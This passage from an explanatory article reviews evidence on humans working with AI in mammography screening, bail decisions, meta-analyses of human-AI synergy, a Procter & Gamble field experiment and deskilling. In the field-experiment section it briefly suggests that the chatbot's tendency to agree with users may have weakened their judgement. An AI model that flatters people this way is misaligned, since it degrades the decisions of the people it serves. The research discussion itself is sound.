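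Radiologists often overruled the machine. It flagged about 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Following every flag would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. Overruling the machine probably prevented many false alarms, but the figure doesn't show how many of the flagged women they didn't recall had cancer.

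The trial compared a hybrid with pairs of people, so it found augmentation but couldn't test for synergy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, includes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that also tested AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers, and AI alone detected 2% fewer. The 2% gap is small enough to make AI-only screening worth testing, especially with newer systems, but the review concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support replacing radiologists altogether.

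Other screening programmes may not get MASAI's results. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country where radiologists call back few women, and most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The review found that AI systems' accuracy varied widely between studies, and neither the year nor the study design explained the variation. It therefore recommends testing a system locally before relying on it.

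### Judges, bail and two kinds of error

The AI procedure in MASAI detected more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms, so nobody had to decide how many false alarms one extra detection is worth. Usually, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and the best policy can depend on how much weight each error gets.

For example, an American judge may require a defendant to put up money (cash bail) before being released to await trial. The judge can err by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or by releasing someone without bail who then commits a crime or fails to return to court. Suppose that, over 1,000 cases, a judge makes 200 errors of the first kind and 100 of the second, while a machine makes 300 and 60. The machine is better only if a bad release is more than 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. These losses fall mostly on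 defendants and victims, so a court that counted only its own losses would choose badly.

Measuring the errors is difficult because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025) developed a method for comparing a judge alone, a judge with AI and AI alone when chance determines whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. They applied it to their own trial of a risk score that judges see before deciding on bail.

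An invented example shows why the randomisation helps. Two groups each contain 1,000 cases, and judges see recommendations in only one of them.

| Released without cash bail | Judges alone | Judges with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved well | 600 | 570 |
| Did not | 100 | 90 |

Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without recommendations, both groups should contain about the same number of defendants who would behave well if released. If 30 fewer of these defendants went free without bail in the group with recommendations, about 30 more must have faced an unnecessary demand for bail. That group also had 10 fewer bad releases, so the recommendations helped only if a bad release is more than three times as serious as an unnecessary demand for bail. Anyone can make this comparison with their own weights, without knowing how each defendant would have behaved.

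Evaluating the machine alone is harder because it might have released people whom the judge required to post bail, and how they would have behaved without bail is unknown.

In the real trial, the recommendations didn't make the judges' decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The stakes are high in both courtrooms and cancer screening, but the machine improved the result only in screening. On these findings, a court would pay for the software without getting more accurate decisions.

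A less accurate policy can still be the better choice if one kind of error counts for more than another. If most defendants would have behaved well, a machine that required cash bail from every defendant would be wrong about most of them. But it would never make a bad release, so someone who cared only about bad releases would have to rank it first.

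## What experiments have measured

The results described so far conflict partly because the experiments used different tasks, people and machines. A meta-analysis pools such results to estimate an average effect and to see what makes it larger or smaller. Later work on hybrids builds on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who searched 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and reported 370 effect sizes, mostly for older kinds of AI than today's chatbots.

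Average augmentation was *g* = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Average synergy was −0.23, so people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this was their most surprising finding.

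### Birds and fake reviews

These data include the fake-review and bird tasks from the first section. A rough calculation shows how well people chose when they disagreed with the machine. It assumes that the errors were independent and that people kept their answer whenever the machine agreed with it.

| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Machine alone | 73% | 73% |
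| Both together | 69% | 90% |
| Disagreements settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Needed to match the better one alone | 69% | 61% |

People settled too few disagreements correctly on the reviews, but far more than they needed to on the birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. But the machine's mistakes may also have been easier to spot in bird pictures than in hotel reviews, regardless of a person's skill.

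The same pattern appears in the full data. Average synergy was 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. In the second group, average augmentation was 0.74, so the AI was about 1.3 standard deviations (0.74 + 0.54) ahead of people working alone, and people who used it closed a little under 60% of that gap.

### The update on generative AI

Newer experiments mostly use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, instead of the image classifiers and risk scores used in earlier ones. The October 2026 run of AutoAnalysis, the self-updating analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only experiments with generative AI and shares almost no papers with the 2024 analysis.

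| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

Much better AI didn't bring synergy on average. The difference between the two synergy estimates is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that hybrids have got worse either.

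The 2024 analysis included only papers that also tested the machine alone. The update dropped that requirement, and only 54 of its 451 experiments included such a test. Those 54 may be unusual, because researchers probably test the machine alone more often when they expect it to do well, and a strong machine makes synergy harder to achieve.

The measure is also slightly biased against synergy, because its baseline is the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to overstate the better one's true performance. If the person and the machine perform equally well, and the experiment measures each about as precisely as a group of 50 participants allows, the bias is about 0.08. That is too small to explain an average of −0.35, and it shrinks when one is clearly better.

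Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual experiments explained their results. Without the 8 outliers among the 54, synergy was −0.20, still clearly negative. Removing 49 outliers from the augmentation data lowered average augmentation only from 0.53 to 0.45. But smaller experiments showed larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard correction for missing studies added none, but the researchers say this doesn't settle whether such studies exist.

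### How far the average can be trusted

The researchers registered the rules for selecting and analysing papers, then used AI agents to do most of the work on the update. The agents followed citations in both directions from papers that earlier searches and reviews had found, and collected 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 of these after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after looking at the full papers. Then they extracted each experiment's scores, group sizes and features.

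OpenAI models did this work, and Claude Fable 5.1 checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose where it couldn't get the text. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or group size in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. Even a perfect result on 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers, and models from different companies can make the same mistake. The researchers also checked samples of the same size themselves and describe this as a sanity check.

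The larger problem in applying the average is how much the experiments differ. In the update, 93.8% of the variation between synergy results reflected real differences instead of chance, as measured by the *I*² statistic.

*I*² is only the share of the variation that comes from real differences between experiments, so it doesn't show how far apart the true effects are. The confidence interval and the number of experiments imply, very roughly, that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.6. If they follow a bell curve around −0.35, about 28% of the experiments had real synergy. An employer therefore can't conclude from the average that a particular human-machine combination will fail, and needs to know what the successful ones had in common.

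### What the better hybrids had in common

Features that go with larger or smaller effects are called moderators. Both analyses looked at several.

| Feature | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Who is better alone | More augmentation when the AI is better, but synergy only when people are | More augmentation when the AI is better |
| Type of task | Synergy of −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creating content | AI far ahead of people on decisions, roughly level on creating content |
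| Division of labour | No clear effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI explains its answers | No clear effect | More augmentation |

The clearest recurring finding is that people gain more from a machine that is better than they are at the task, as one would expect.

The type of task matters in both analyses, but in different ways. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found a clear difference in synergy between decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options, and creation tasks, where they write or make something. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the gain of 0.19 on those tasks could have been due to chance. They suggested that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts, such as standard paragraphs, that a machine can fill in.

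The update suggests a simpler explanation. Generative AI was well ahead of people on decision tasks and about level with them on creation tasks, so hybrids had to beat a much stronger performer on decisions. Creation tasks may therefore lose their advantage if machines pull ahead there too.

By 2024, only three experiments, with four effect sizes, had divided the work so that the person and the machine handled different parts. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so there was no clear effect. With more data, the update found an association between dividing the work and synergy (*p* = .031). That fits the earlier models of divided jobs, but the evidence is still weak because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Ten tests of features that make no difference have a 40% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below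 .05.

No one assigned these features at random across the experiments. Studies that divided the work may also have used more skilled people or more suitable tasks, and the researchers tested each feature separately, so they couldn't separate the effects. For example, participants recruited through online crowdwork platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, which could mean that experts use AI better or that people doing quick online jobs put in less effort. The researchers call the results exploratory and recommend using them to choose what to test next.

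### Did people have a chance to learn?

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most experiments didn't let participants find this out. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led the work, which has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Max Planck Neuroscience's summary, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the paper concludes that the 2024 verdict was "overly pessimistic".

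The researchers re-examined the same 74 papers and 370 effect sizes. Two people independently recorded whether each experiment offered practice, repeated sessions or feedback (telling participants the right answer after a decision). The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't.

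Berger and colleagues compared synergy between experimental conditions with and without feedback. They used a Bayesian method that averages over many statistical models, including some that allow for unpublished results.

| Conditions | Feedback | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | No | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
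| AI explained its answers | Yes | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all conditions, the evidence that feedback made a difference was weak. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more strongly the data support an effect than no effect, was 2.4. Among conditions with explanations, it was 21, which is strong evidence, and feedback was associated with an increase in synergy of about 0.6. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

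The proposed reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive. Someone who never learns the outcome can't tell which explanations to believe, while someone who does may notice, for instance, that the machine errs whenever it relies on a particular detail. This could also be why explanations made no clear difference on average in 2024, since that average combined conditions where they were associated with gains and conditions where they were associated with losses.

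The positive result rests on little evidence. Its interval includes zero, and the 24 effect sizes come from at most four papers. Those papers may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using tasks on which people and machines were more evenly matched. The researchers tried to rule this out by adding each of the moderators from 2024 in turn. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 models, but this can't rule out unrecorded differences. They acknowledge that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show that it causes the gain.

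Their data could also understate learning, because most papers report only an average over the whole session. Suppose a pair's accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 82% while the machine stays at 78%. The pair's average is 76%, lower than the machine's, even though the pair beats the machine throughout the last third of the session. The researchers had case-by-case data for three studies. In these, people learned to follow a better machine only when there were useful signs of when it was right.

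Whether laboratory experiments underestimate how well people and machines work together also depends on how soon workers in a given job find out if they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day. A claims handler who wrongly rejects a claim may never find out unless the customer complains, and a radiologist may wait two years for a missed cancer to appear. For jobs like claims handling and radiology, experiments without feedback may be fairly realistic. Employers who want workers to learn from their mistakes would have to arrange feedback, for example by having experts recheck a sample of past cases.

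The reanalysis provides little evidence about chatbots, because only one of the ten papers with feedback involved creating something (translated computer code). Stefan Herzog, who co-led the reanalysis, told Max Planck Neuroscience that conversation could make feedback and explanations more personal, but that a chatbot's answers don't count as independent feedback because they can be wrong.

### A field experiment at Procter & Gamble

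All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online settings. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI with professionals doing something close to their normal work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their business units, such as baby care or grooming, and managers were to see the best proposals.

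Employees were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair combined a researcher with someone from the commercial side, as the company's teams usually do. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

| Who developed the proposal | Proposals | Quality compared with one person alone | Share rated in the top 10% |
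|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

AI clearly improved the work of individuals. One person with AI produced work rated about 10% higher than that of a person alone, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations, and did at least as well as two people without AI. Adding AI to pairs raised quality by only about 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance.

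The experiment included no proposals written by the chatbot alone, so it can't show whether professionals working with the chatbot did better than the chatbot would have by itself. This matters because many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text almost word for word from the AI's output. That doesn't prove they contributed little, since they might have steered the chatbot with good questions or rejected several poor drafts. Having the same experts rate some unedited GPT-4 proposals would have shown how much the professionals added.

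The researchers did measure one human contribution, which was choosing among ideas. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with 37% for those with AI and 20% for a random choice. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because their five were better on average. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the chatbot's tendency to agree may have weakened people's judgement, or that people may have been less familiar with ideas they hadn't fully worked out themselves.

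Considering labour costs alongside quality scores gives a closer estimate of net value. Dell'Acqua and colleagues put the cost of a session for about 800 professionals at more than a million dollars, or at least $1,250 each. One person with AI therefore produced a proposal as good as a pair's for about half the labour cost, excluding the fee for the AI.

The company cared most about outstanding proposals, and pairs with AI had the highest chance of producing one, at 15%. But a pair takes two people's time. If two people had worked separately with AI, each with a 7.7% chance of an outstanding proposal, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been 14.8%, which is nearly the same. This assumes that their results are independent and that someone can recognise the better proposal. The results might not be fully independent, because proposals written with AI were more similar to each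 other in meaning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pairing people is the best use of their time once they have AI.

The researchers argue that even a modestly higher chance of a major product could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a projection, because they didn't follow the proposals to market. Procter & Gamble employs some of the researchers and gave money to the Harvard institute involved.

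Field experiments can measure effects that accuracy scores miss. In one, when people worked alone without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared with AI. Participants with AI also reported more enthusiasm and, for the most part, less frustration, but these reactions may fade because they followed a single day with a fairly new tool.

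### What happens to people's own skills

A human-machine team can perform well while the person in it gets worse at the job. This matters when the machine is unavailable or when the person is supposed to catch its mistakes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious spots. They looked only at examinations done without the system, in the three months before and after it arrived.

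Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have come to rely on the system's prompts and looked less carefully without them. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost a skill or only a habit of attention, which might return quickly.

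*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which some high-school students in Turkey had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice results were 48% better than those of students without it. On a later test without AI, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

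If the experiment with students had stopped after the practice session, it would have recorded only strong augmentation. The students were learning a skill for the first time and risked not acquiring it, while the endoscopists risked losing a skill they already had. The results with hints suggest that the tool's design can make a large difference to the students' risk.

A calculation of a tool's net value can include skill loss. Suppose a tool raises a worker's accuracy by 4 points when it is available, but skill loss lowers it by 6 points when it isn't. The tool then improves average accuracy only if it is available for more than 60% of cases. The required share is higher if the unaided cases are the serious ones, such as work during a system failure.

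### What the experiments leave out

Neither meta-analysis includes the cost of production or the loss from errors, so choosing a policy by performance scores can be a mistake even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a machine makes six errors per hundred cases, costing $50 each, and a hybrid makes four, costing $100 each because people override the machine on the most important cases. The hybrid is more accurate, but its errors cost $400 per hundred cases instead of $300, and the person's wages add to that.

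The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither the person nor the machine can do alone, since there would be no separate scores to compare. A hybrid that could do such a task would be the clearest success. In more than 95% of the hybrids studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so the average is weak evidence about other arrangements, such as letting the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high.

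Results also go out of date quickly. Procter & Gamble employees used GPT-4 in mid-2024, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues published the results in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. The self-updating analysis lags too, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear in journals and conferences.

This delay probably makes the published results on synergy too favourable to hybrids. Newer machines do better alone, and the 2024 data suggest that people are least likely to add anything when the machine outperforms them. Better explanations or more experienced users could have the opposite effect. A company can avoid the delay by testing its own staff with the current model. In the MIT Sloan article, Michelle Vaccaro recommends that organisations run randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together.

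Such a test has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a researcher needs about 63 people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which might still be valuable in an expensive job, takes about 390 in each. Testing whether feedback helps would require more groups, and measuring skill loss would require bringing the same people back later to work without the machine.
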